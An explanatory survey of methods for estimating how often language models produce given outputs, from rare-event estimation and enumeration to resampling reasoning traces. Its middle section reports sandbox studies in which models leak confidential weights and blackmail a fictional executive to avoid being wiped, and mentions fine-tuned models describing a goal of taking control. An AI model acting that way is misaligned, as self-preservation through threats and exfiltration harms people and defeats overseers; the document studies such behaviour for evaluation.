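A model can have a one-in-a-million failure rate in two ways. It might produce a harmful text with probability one in a million on every prompt, or it might always respond harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the rest. If users send a million different prompts once each, either model will produce about one harmful text. An evaluator who instead repeats the same prompt a million times will probably catch the first kind of failure but almost certainly miss the second. Greedy decoding removes only the first kind.

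Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that a model produces only on rare prompts. They fixed a distribution of random prompts and a target token, and estimated how often greedy decoding would choose that token next. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To establish the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and prompt distribution. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

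Importance sampling over prompts has been compared with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling concentrates on prompts that push the model towards the target token, then reweights them to correct for oversampling. In activation extrapolation, the evaluator instead runs ordinary random prompts, records the model's internal activations just before the output, and fits a distribution to them. The estimate is the probability that this distribution gives to activations that would produce the target token. The best version of activation extrapolation splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ records into $n^2$ artificial ones.

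Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding prompts that trigger the output, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is practically impossible. The probability of any particular output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. For a model that misbehaves only after a secret password, finding the trigger would be similarly hard, but treating its behaviour as random might not help.

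In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no prompt that triggered them. They instead break the rare event into a series of likelier steps. They score activations by how close they come to producing the target token, and raise the required score in stages. At each stage they discard the activations that fall short, copy the others and vary the copies slightly. If a tenth of the activations that pass each stage also pass the next, nine stages correspond to a probability of $0.1^9$, or one in a billion, but the evaluator never has to observe anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. This method almost eliminates the zero estimates, but the varied activations come from a fitted distribution and may not correspond to any real prompt,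 so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the fit is.

Which method performed best depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than the best earlier one for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied for the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton had used a score that penalises underestimates more heavily. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat{p}$, it is

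$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7 on this scale, while one ten times too high receives 1.4. Activation extrapolation could rank higher under such scoring because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to risk a release might reasonably prefer overestimates, but someone choosing which of a thousand possible failures to investigate would waste effort on false alarms.

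## Can outputs be listed and grouped instead of sampled?

The methods described so far draw completions at random, but a language model also assigns a computable probability to every text. In principle, an evaluator could list all the texts, add up the probabilities of the ones of interest, and have no sampling error. There are too many texts to do this for any but the shortest answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even finding the single most probable text of a given length by listing them all means scoring as many candidates as the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length.

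Evaluators can still list some of the outputs because the possible texts form a tree, as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes. The prompt is the root, each possible next token starts a branch, and the probability of a branch is the total probability of all the texts on it. If the branch that begins "Sorry, purple" has a probability of one in a billion, an evaluator can skip it and lose at most one billionth of the distribution.

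### Short answers, fixed options and patterns

Listing every output works when only a few answers are allowed. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, computed the probability that early LLaMA models gave to each two-digit decimal from 0.00 to 0.99, and to each of 468 sentences from a tiny grammar ("the cat liked the dog"). They also added up these probabilities to see how often a model would give an allowed answer.

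That total matters because evaluators often rescale the options' probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives option A a 3% probability and option B 1%, and would otherwise reply that the question is unclear. After rescaling, A has 75%, although the model would output neither option 96% of the time. The options also mustn't overlap. The probability that an answer begins with "the moon" already includes answers that begin with "the moon landing", so adding the two probabilities would count those answers twice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) proves that the total can't exceed 1 if no option is the beginning of another.

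A pattern can define the allowed answers when there are too many to write out. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2023) describes software that lets an evaluator specify the texts of interest with a regular expression, a notation for patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". Ten million strings fit that pattern, but the software extends only partial strings that can still match it and can try the most probable ones first.

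### The probability of a given text

An evaluator who already has the text can compute its probability in a single run of the model, without searching for it. Researchers use this to measure whether a model has memorised its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 1 13B, given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, continues with the book's exact words 14.31% of the time under top-k sampling at $k = 40$. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different text, so the usual greedy test for exact matches would have missed this memorisation. Ten random draws would all miss it 21% of the time.

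A continuation that differs from the original by one comma raises the same copyright concerns, but there are too many near-matches to list. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than $10^{12}$ texts differ from the original in at most two tokens. Cooper and colleagues therefore use beam search. At each position they keep the 20 most probable openings, extend each with its 40 most probable next tokens, and keep the 20 most probable results. At the last position they keep all 800 texts and add up the exact probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. The sum for the *Gatsby* passage was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact words.

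The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other near-matches. The search takes about as much computation as 20 random draws. Cooper and colleagues calculate that reliably estimating a near-match probability of 0.1% by plain sampling would take about 100,000 draws, which would contain about 100 near-matches. The search saves much less computation for common outputs, since 20 plain draws would be enough to estimate a probability of 71.6% to within about 10 percentage points. In a test on a passage with a near-match probability of about 1%, the bound was 89% of the average estimate from 10,000 draws.

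A model may have memorised text even if the lower bound is zero. The method can also compute an upper bound by adding the probability of every dropped opening that could still have led to a near-match. This bound is often loose because it counts an opening's full probability even if few of its continuations would match.

### Searching the most probable branch first

Beam search keeps a fixed number of openings at each length. Best-first search keeps one queue of openings of all lengths and always takes the most probable one. If that opening is a complete text, the search lists it. Otherwise, the search replaces it with its possible extensions.

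| Step | Taken from the queue | Result | Probability listed | Probability unexplored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt | Adds "No" (0.60), "Yes" (0.30) and "Maybe" (0.10) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "No" | Adds "No." (0.42) and "No, never." (0.18) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "No." | Lists it | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 4 | "Yes" | Adds "Yes." (0.24) and "Yes, if cooked." (0.06) | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 5 | "Yes." | Lists it | 0.66 | 0.34 |
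| 6 | "No, never." | Lists it | 0.84 | 0.16 |

A text is never more probable than its own opening, so complete texts come off the queue in decreasing order of probability. After step 6, the highest probability left in the queue is 0.10, so no unlisted text can be more probable than that. The evaluator also knows the total unexplored probability exactly, whereas a random sample only allows an estimate of it. If the listed texts that permit eating the mushroom add up to 24%, the true rate of such answers is certain to be between 24% and 40%.

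With a real vocabulary, step 1 would add 50,000 entries to the queue. *Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026), which uses best-first search to speed up text generation, avoids this by adding at most two entries at a time. One is the same opening with its last token replaced by the next most probable one, and the other is the opening extended by its most probable next token.

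The bounds are tight only if the search covers most of the distribution. To rule out harmful answers that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would have to search until less than 0.0001 of the probability remained unexplored. This is infeasible for long answers. If each text has a probability of $10^{-46}$, a list of a billion texts covers only $10^{-37}$ of the distribution. Coverage also depends on how many good answers a task allows. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) found that lists of the most probable outputs covered much less of the total probability in translation than in grammar correction.

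*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the search to longer answers in mathematics and programming. The method first produces the greedy answer and notes the alternatives at each token. It then returns to the most probable alternative not yet tried, completes it greedily, and repeats. No text appears twice, and the model doesn't recompute shared openings. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, taking the majority answer from eight listed texts solved 44.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.9% for eight random draws under the same truncation rule.

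Such a list is good for finding answers but isn't a sample. Suppose it contains one text with a 40% probability that gives the answer 12, and five texts with a 4% probability each that give 15. Most of the listed texts give 15, although the model gives 12 at least twice as often as it produces those five texts combined. Li and colleagues could weight each text's vote by its known probability, but they found equal votes more robust for accuracy. Their coverage measure also applies only to the truncated distribution.

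### One text, several tokenisations

Calculating the probability of a text has a complication that sampling avoids. A model produces tokens, and different sequences of tokens can spell the same characters. "Unlucky" might be "un" + "lucky" or "unl" + "ucky". The reader sees the same word either way, so its probability is the sum over all the token sequences $t$ that spell the string $s$:

$$p(s) = \sum_{t \,:\, \mathrm{spell}(t) = s} p(t)$$

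If the first sequence has a probability of 2.0%, the second 0.3%, and all others together 0.1%, the model writes "unlucky" 2.4% of the time. So the 14.31% for the *Gatsby* passage is, strictly, a lower bound on the probability of the printed words, because it covers only one tokenisation.

A string of $n$ characters can have up to $2^{n-1}$ tokenisations, so summing over all of them is often infeasible too. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use beam search to find the most probable tokenisations and report that even a small beam approximates the sum well.

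Using only the standard tokenisation can produce large errors when a text breaks off in the middle of a word. The standard tokenisation of "Hello, worl" ends in "wor" + "l", a combination that was rare in GPT-2's training data. The model's most probable continuation is "wide", which gives "Hello, worlwide". Vieira and colleagues instead considered every token sequence that begins with those characters. A single sequence, in which "world" is one token, accounted for 98.2% of their total probability, so the next letter is almost certainly "d".

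A stray space at the end of a prompt can cause a similar error. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the word "one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, the usual calculation gives $5 \times 10^{-7}$, because the model normally produces the space and the word as a single token. An evaluator who makes this mistake when scoring fixed options could conclude that the model doesn't know the proverb.

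Researchers also differ on which tokenisations to count. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) includes only sequences that the tokeniser itself could produce, which keeps the tree small. Vieira and colleagues include every sequence that spells the string. Their definition is the right one for an output rate, since a model can generate a non-standard sequence that gives the user the same text.

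### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group answers by meaning instead of spelling. They draw several answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other, according to a second model. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. If group $g$ has probability $p_g$, the semantic entropy in bits is

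$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

It is 0 if every answer means the same thing and 1 if two meanings are equally common.

Suppose ten answers to "When did the bridge open?" are "1932" (four times), "It opened in 1932" (twice), "March 1932" (twice), "The 1930s" (once) and "1923" (once). The number and size of the groups depend heavily on the grouping rule.

| Two answers belong together if | Groups | Largest group | Entropy |
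|---|---|---|---|
| They have the same wording | 5 | 40% | 2.12 bits |
| Each implies the other | 4 | 60% | 1.57 bits |
| They could both be true | 2 | 90% | 0.47 bits |

"March 1932" implies "1932" but not the reverse, so the second rule separates them. That is right only if the month matters to the user. The third rule can give different groups depending on the order of comparison, because "March 1932" and "August 1932" are both compatible with "The 1930s" but not with each other.

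A model that always gives the same wrong year has an entropy of zero, so low entropy doesn't mean an answer is correct. Entropy estimated from a small sample also tends to be too low, since ten draws can show at most ten meanings, which limits the estimate to about 3.3 bits.

The grouping rule affects exact probabilities in the same way. In the memorisation study by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 2 70B had a probability below 0.1% of exactly reproducing each of 1,606 *Gatsby* passages, but a probability above 0.1% when texts within five edits also counted. For one passage with a near-match probability of 78%, a typical difference was a space after a dash, so whether the model has memorised the passage depends almost entirely on whether that space counts as a difference.

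### Drawing until the set contains an acceptable answer

Sometimes a user only needs a set of answers that includes a good one, not the whole distribution. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee for such sets. The method draws one answer at a time and discards any that looks poor or too similar to one it has kept. After adding an answer, it scores how likely the set is to contain an acceptable one, and stops when the score passes a threshold.

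The guarantee comes from the way they choose the thresholds. They run the procedure on calibration prompts, for which they can check whether an answer is acceptable. In one task, the prompt is an X-ray, and a report is acceptable if its findings match a radiologist's. They use statistical tests to keep only thresholds under which the procedure fails rarely enough. For a tolerated failure rate $\epsilon$ and an accepted chance $\delta$ of an unlucky calibration set, the result is

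$$\Pr\big(\Pr(\text{the set contains an acceptable answer}) \ge 1-\epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over new prompts, and the outer one is over calibration sets. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the calibration has at least a 95% chance of producing a procedure that succeeds on at least 90% of new prompts. If each draw had a 20% chance of giving an acceptable answer, whatever the prompt, 11 unfiltered draws would be enough to reach 90%. If the model could never give an acceptable answer to 15% of prompts, no number of draws would reach 90%, and the calibration should usually find no valid thresholds.

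The acceptable answer may be one among many bad ones, and the guarantee doesn't identify it. Quach and colleagues partly address this with a second procedure that picks out individual statements likely to be correct. The 90% is also an average over prompts. If one X-ray in ten shows a rare disease, the procedure could fail on all of those X-rays and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Because the software removes near-duplicates, the finished set contains almost no information about how often the model gives each answer.

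### Asking a model for the distribution

It takes less compute to ask the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who propose this method in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. They attribute the usual lack of variety partly to post-training, because human raters tend to prefer familiar-sounding text.

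This is useful for showing a range of answers, but it doesn't measure how the model responds to an ordinary request. A joke with a stated probability of 15% won't necessarily appear in 15% of replies to "Tell me a joke about coffee". Like the words in the list Ilia and Aziz requested from ChatGPT, the jokes aren't independent replies to the ordinary prompt.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can sample from a distribution they can describe. They asked Qwen and Gemini models to pick a value from a stated distribution, such as a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and repeated the request in 1,024 independent calls. The models' reasoning showed a good understanding of the target distribution, but their answers didn't follow it. For every model and distribution in the main comparison, the probability that correct sampling would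 produce a mismatch at least as large as the observed one was below $10^{-41}$.

With 1,024 draws, such a test can detect fairly small biases, so the size of the mismatch is more informative than the test result. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%. The total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model, before post-training, gave every digit between 5% and 14%, and the distance was 0.12. This supports the claim in *Verbalized Sampling* that post-training narrows outputs, though choosing digits is very different from creative writing.

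Sometimes the bias followed the order of the options instead of their content. When the options were "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up", but they favoured "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" came first. Changing the temperature didn't remove the bias. In a security example, three Gemini models had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who learned their biases would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random choice.

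The 1,024 draws are good evidence about each model's output distribution for that prompt, but that distribution differs from the one the prompt requests. The token sampler did not cause the difference. When Gu and colleagues supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted it into a uniformly distributed digit, and those with at least 8 billion could also convert it into a draw from a bell curve. The larger models can do the arithmetic but lack a source of randomness. Giving them a programming tool helped only when the code set a fresh seed, because the tool otherwise tended to return the same "random" value on every call.

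Lists generated in a single response came closer to a uniform distribution than single answers did, which fits the greater variety that *Verbalized Sampling* reports. But the lists sometimes repeated a pattern every ten values, often had the wrong length, and began with values that didn't follow the target distribution. In 2023, Renda and colleagues had found that single answers were closer to the target than lists. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because most of the models in the 2023 study were base models, and accuracy depended on having enough examples from the target distribution in the prompt.

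The probabilities a model outputs for its own answers are only estimates. An evaluator can check them by repeating the ordinary prompt and counting how often each answer appears.

### How people read twenty outputs

Even a good sample is useful only if people can read it correctly. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. Many sampled five to ten outputs to see how a model tends to respond to a prompt, and found long lists overwhelming. One researcher wanted to find unusual answers from a model that was not yet available to programmers, so she recruited her husband and a student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

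The team then built a tool that merges outputs into a graph. Each output is a path from left to right. Words that several outputs share become a single larger node, and the paths split where the texts differ. They compared the graph with a plain scrolling list in three online studies, and every participant used both. The texts were short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game.

| Task | Participants analysed | Difference in accuracy |
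|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more diverse | 36 | Graph better by 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List better by 6 points |
| Compare two sets of 20 outputs | 40 | List better by 10 points |

The questions about one set covered the most frequent name, the main theme, recurring phrases, and the rough percentage of outputs that mentioned something. In the comparison of two sets, the list was better for judging how often names and phrases appeared. In all three studies, people still said the graph gave them a better understanding of the range and distribution of outputs, even though it made their answers less accurate in two of them.

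The result for single sets is the least secure, because 18 of the 44 participants didn't finish with both displays and were excluded from the analysis. In the diversity task, Reif and colleagues counted the set with the higher temperature as the more diverse one. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so in some pairs the lower-temperature set may have had more variety.

In the other two tasks, the correct answers came from the 20 outputs on the screen, not from the model's output distribution. A participant who noticed that 6 of 20 monsters were forest spirits would get full marks, but the rate for the prompt could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Neither display showed this uncertainty. The graph also has its own grouping rule. It merges words whose similarity score passes an adjustable threshold, so a lower threshold makes the same outputs look more alike. For long or very different texts,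 the paths rarely rejoin and the graph becomes unreadable. Adding more outputs would narrow the range of possible rates but make such a graph even harder to read.

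## Can one reasoning trace explain a model's decision?

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is a random draw like any other output, but it often reads like an explanation. If a model writes "my survival comes first" and then threatens an engineer who is about to switch it off, a reader will probably conclude that it made the threat to survive. But another run of the same prompt might reach the same decision through different sentences, or reach a different decision.

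*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a fictional sandbox in which a model could either send confidential model weights to an unauthorised outsider or refuse. The model chose to send them in 24 of 30 runs, and its next action matched its choice every time. Someone who read only one run would have seen the model leak the weights or, one time in five, refuse.

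Running the same prompt many times shows how often a model makes each decision, but not which parts of a reasoning trace influence the decision. To find that out, researchers keep the trace up to a chosen point and resample the rest.

### Cutting a trace and regenerating the rest

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, argue that a single trace can't show what caused a decision. Their method tests one sentence, $S$, at a time:

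1. Keep the prompt and the part of the trace before $S$, and delete the rest.
2. Have the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation opens with a new sentence in place of $S$.
3. Set aside the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as $S$.
4. Have the model also continue 100 times from just after $S$, so that $S$ stays in.
5. Compare the decisions in the two groups.

If $p$ is the distribution of decisions without the sentence and $q$ the distribution with it, the sentence's counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

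$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can restate the idea later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering one step at a time gave uninformative results, which it attributes to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from the other steps. To keep the idea from returning, Macar and colleagues repeat the removal. They find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to $S$. If it is close enough, they cut the text there and regenerate, repeating this until no sentence is close enough. The resilience of $S$ is the number of rounds its idea survives. Counterfactual++ importance is the importance recalculated using only continuations in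 which the idea never returns.

The table applies this to two sentences with invented blackmail rates.

| Sentence | Rate with the sentence | Rate after one replacement | Rate if the idea never returns | Importance | Counterfactual++ importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My survival comes first" | 60% | 58% | 57% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| "I will threaten to expose Kyle" | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 1.36 |

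The last figure is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)+0.8\ln(0.8/0.1)$. The threat seems to matter little after one replacement, because the model usually generates it again. If the threat reappears after each of the first three regenerations but not after the fourth, its resilience is 3.

### Does a stated wish to survive cause blackmail?

Macar and colleagues used a scenario adapted from earlier Anthropic research. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from its inbox that Kyle, an executive, will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models (two from the Qwen family, a Llama derivative and DeepSeek-R1), and generated 100 continuations per sentence at temperature 0.7.

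Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about 1 to 4 rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and the blackmail rate was near 60%, that would mean the rate changed by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding self-preservation sentences to the traces had almost no effect. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage over Kyle and planning how to use it.

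The low importance is more convincing than the contrast with plans. Plans score highly partly by definition, because a continuation that never mentions threatening Kyle can hardly end in a threat. Selecting continuations by what they contain after the cut can also bias the comparison. Two sentences count as similar if their similarity score is above the median, so a long continuation will often contain something "similar" to $S$, and the continuations that don't may be unusually short. The resilience is low only in relative terms. If an idea has the same chance of returning in every round, an average resilience of 1 to 4 means that it returns 50% to 80% of the time.

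The scores are also surprisingly small. Two sets of 100 continuations from the same distribution, with two common outcomes, would differ by about 0.01 on average by chance. Scores of 0.001 to 0.003 therefore suggest that the researchers pooled or smoothed the counts, or that many decisions were almost certain with or without the sentence, which would leave little room for an effect to appear.

Even a perfectly measured score of zero would show only that *writing* the sentence made no difference. The prompt already includes Kyle's plan to wipe the model, and it stays there when a researcher deletes a sentence from the trace. That information could influence every continuation, including those with no mention of survival. To test whether the threat of being wiped leads to blackmail, a researcher would have to remove it from the prompt. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and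 don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation occurs in these models, since a model's internal processes may differ from its text.

Inferring a motive from the decision alone is no more reliable. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a grader to judge whether a decision is "driven by a self-preservation instinct", but the grader's instructions count any decision that helps preserve the model. A model could make such a decision for another reason, such as finishing its task. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because its account may change from one sample to the next. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), which examines models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, one answer described an "ultimate goal" of taking control, while another denied any hidden goals and then described a secret protocol.

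### Sentences from outside the trace

Researchers have often tested traces by inserting sentences of their own. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling at the same point until the model produced a sentence with the desired meaning, such as doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled ones reduced them by up to 100%. In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if the added sentence were absent after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones.

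A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences could therefore wrongly conclude that the trace doesn't influence the decision. On mathematics problems, however, the model ignored more of the resampled sentences (32.3%) than the handwritten ones (9.2%).

### When the cause is missing from the text

A trace may not mention what influenced the decision. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, cut the trace off after each sentence in turn, and generated 100 continuations from each cut. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more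 of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual.

They conclude that the hint nudges many small choices instead of causing one identifiable false step. But they had picked only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so keeping more of a trace should make that answer more likely even without a hint. A comparison with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would have been useful. Better evidence comes from their full set of traces, in which "Wait", a word that often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

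In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. For each of eight résumés and each version of the candidate's name, the researchers generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence. They averaged the effects of sentences with similar meanings. Variants of "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" decisions for all eight résumés, by as much as 7.5 points. Smaller effects are less reliable, since even "The candidate is John Smith", which should hardly matter, had effects from −2.6 to +1.5 points. For four résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the sentences that most favoured an interview, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points, although it seems like a reason to reject someone.

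Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a reasoning trace reveals which steps matter. They generated 50 continuations from each step of mathematics traces and measured how much the step changed the probability of the model's final answer. In one trace, two sentences raised the possibility of an earlier mistake. The first had no effect, while the second increased the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. For a small Qwen3 model, only 1.8% of steps had a clear effect of more than 10 percentage points. Other language models tried to identify these steps by reading the traces, and the best scored about one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Additional training helped much more with wrong answers than with correct ones.

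Sometimes no single step in the trace determines the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts a trace at every length, makes the model answer immediately, and compares the answer's probability with its probability after the full trace. If the two are always equal, the answer depends on the question alone. The trace may also not show clearly when the model decided. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) identifies a written commitment to an action in only 753 of 1,276 decisions.

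### How the answer distribution changes along a trace

Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, follow all the possible final answers as a trace gets longer. They draw one trace per question, stop every 16 tokens, and generate 16 continuations from each stopping point. The share of continuations that end in answer $a$ estimates

$$p_k(a)=P(\text{final answer is } a \mid \text{question and first } k \text{ tokens})$$

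In one of their invented examples, an answer's probability stays at 90% throughout. In another, it rises from 10% to 40% and then 90%. The logged answer will probably be the same, but in the second case the model's most likely answer changed along the way.

The researchers applied this to sixteen open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and classified the traces. In a "rescue", the correct answer isn't the most probable at first but is by the end. In an "escape", it is the most probable at first but not at the end. A "fragile success" is a trace whose logged answer is correct although another answer is more probable at the end. A "stochastic miss" is one whose logged answer is wrong although the correct answer is the most probable. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these types.

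Differences among traces from the same model and benchmark accounted for between half and 88% of the variance, depending on the measure, which was more than differences between models or between benchmarks. This doesn't show how much traces for the *same* question differ, because each question had only one trace. Some of the variance is also noise from using 16 continuations. Even if two answers stayed at exactly 50% throughout a trace, the estimated leader would change at about 64% of the steps, counting moves into or out of a tie as changes.

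Other evidence suggests the answer is often settled well before the trace ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Confidence in the final answer typically jumped at a single sentence, after 13–23% of the trace for a Gemma model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often "rechecked" the answer afterward, with almost no effect on it. The researchers included only traces in which reasoning had substantially raised the model's confidence, so these percentages don't apply to questions the model could answer immediately.

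### Where to cut, and what it costs

The result of resampling depends on where the text is cut. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers at individual tokens and found that one token, sometimes a punctuation mark, could change the outcome. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, after which the model nearly always answered Mia Sara. Cutting only between sentences would show which sentence changed the answer, but not that the change happened at a single token.

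A step's measured effect also depends on what the model does after the cut. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared forced answers with full continuations on 20 mathematics traces. Calculations had the largest effects with forced answers, while plans and changes of mind mattered more with full continuations. A plan such as "convert it to decimal first" doesn't help a model that has to answer immediately, but it can determine which calculations follow. Neither method identifies every step the answer needs. As Du and colleagues point out, a step can be logically necessary and still score zero because the model would have produced it anyway.

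A limit on output length can also distort the comparison. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), reasoning seemed to make a model less likely to settle on a wrong answer when outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, but this apparent benefit disappeared when the limit was raised to 4,096. At the lower limit, 31 of the 35 outputs without a scorable commitment had run out of tokens. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues used a limit of 600 tokens, which may have cut off some longer traces.

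Bogdan and colleagues studied traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations at every sentence produces about 14,400 per trace. If these are on average half as long as the trace, they contain about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,200 times as many as the trace itself. The 16-token method needs only 624 continuations for a 600-token trace, but each estimated probability can have a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points for 100 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. Their method also tests only branches of the chosen trace, so a sentence that has no effect there may still matter in another trace.

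### What one trace can establish

Like any completion, a single trace proves that its outcome is possible. A trace that ends in blackmail also shows that the model can blackmail someone after writing those sentences, even if the stated reason had no influence on the decision. The 80 blackmail traces in the study by Macar and colleagues show that four models can do this, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because the researchers selected them for that outcome. In the sandbox example, the estimated rate of sending the weights, based on 30 runs, is between 61% and 92%.

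## Do outputs sampled in a test represent outputs in use?

OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", which are real user requests that drew bad replies from earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave harassing replies to 21% of them. In ordinary ChatGPT use, about 0.06% of its replies were harassing. Both figures can be accurate because they describe different distributions, so sampling more replies to the challenging prompts would not close the gap.

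The output distributions in earlier sections were for a fixed prompt. The distribution in use averages over everything that users send:

$$P_{\text{use}}(\text{category}) = \sum_x w(x)\,P(\text{category} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole context of a reply, including the user's message, the earlier conversation, tool results and settings, and $w(x)$ is how often that context occurs in use. A test has its own weights in place of $w(x)$. Drawing more completions measures each $P(\text{category} \mid x)$ more precisely but doesn't bring the test's weights closer to $w(x)$.

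If a test's mix of prompts differs from the mix in use, the test can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is difficult. An old model fails on 10% of difficult prompts and on 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones, for a total of about 11 failures per 100,000 prompts in use. A new model fails on 5% of difficult prompts and on 10 in 100,000 ordinary ones, for a total of about 15. A test that contains only difficult prompts would show failures falling by half, although failures in use rise by about a third.

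Spreading a fixed number of samples over many prompts helps only if the prompts resemble those in use. The extreme-value forecasts described earlier depend on the same condition. Rewording a request can change how often it produces harmful outputs by orders of magnitude.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI test an unreleased model on prompts from real use. They take ChatGPT conversations that users had with the current model, pick user messages at random, delete everything after each one, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The current model's earlier replies stay in the conversation unchanged.

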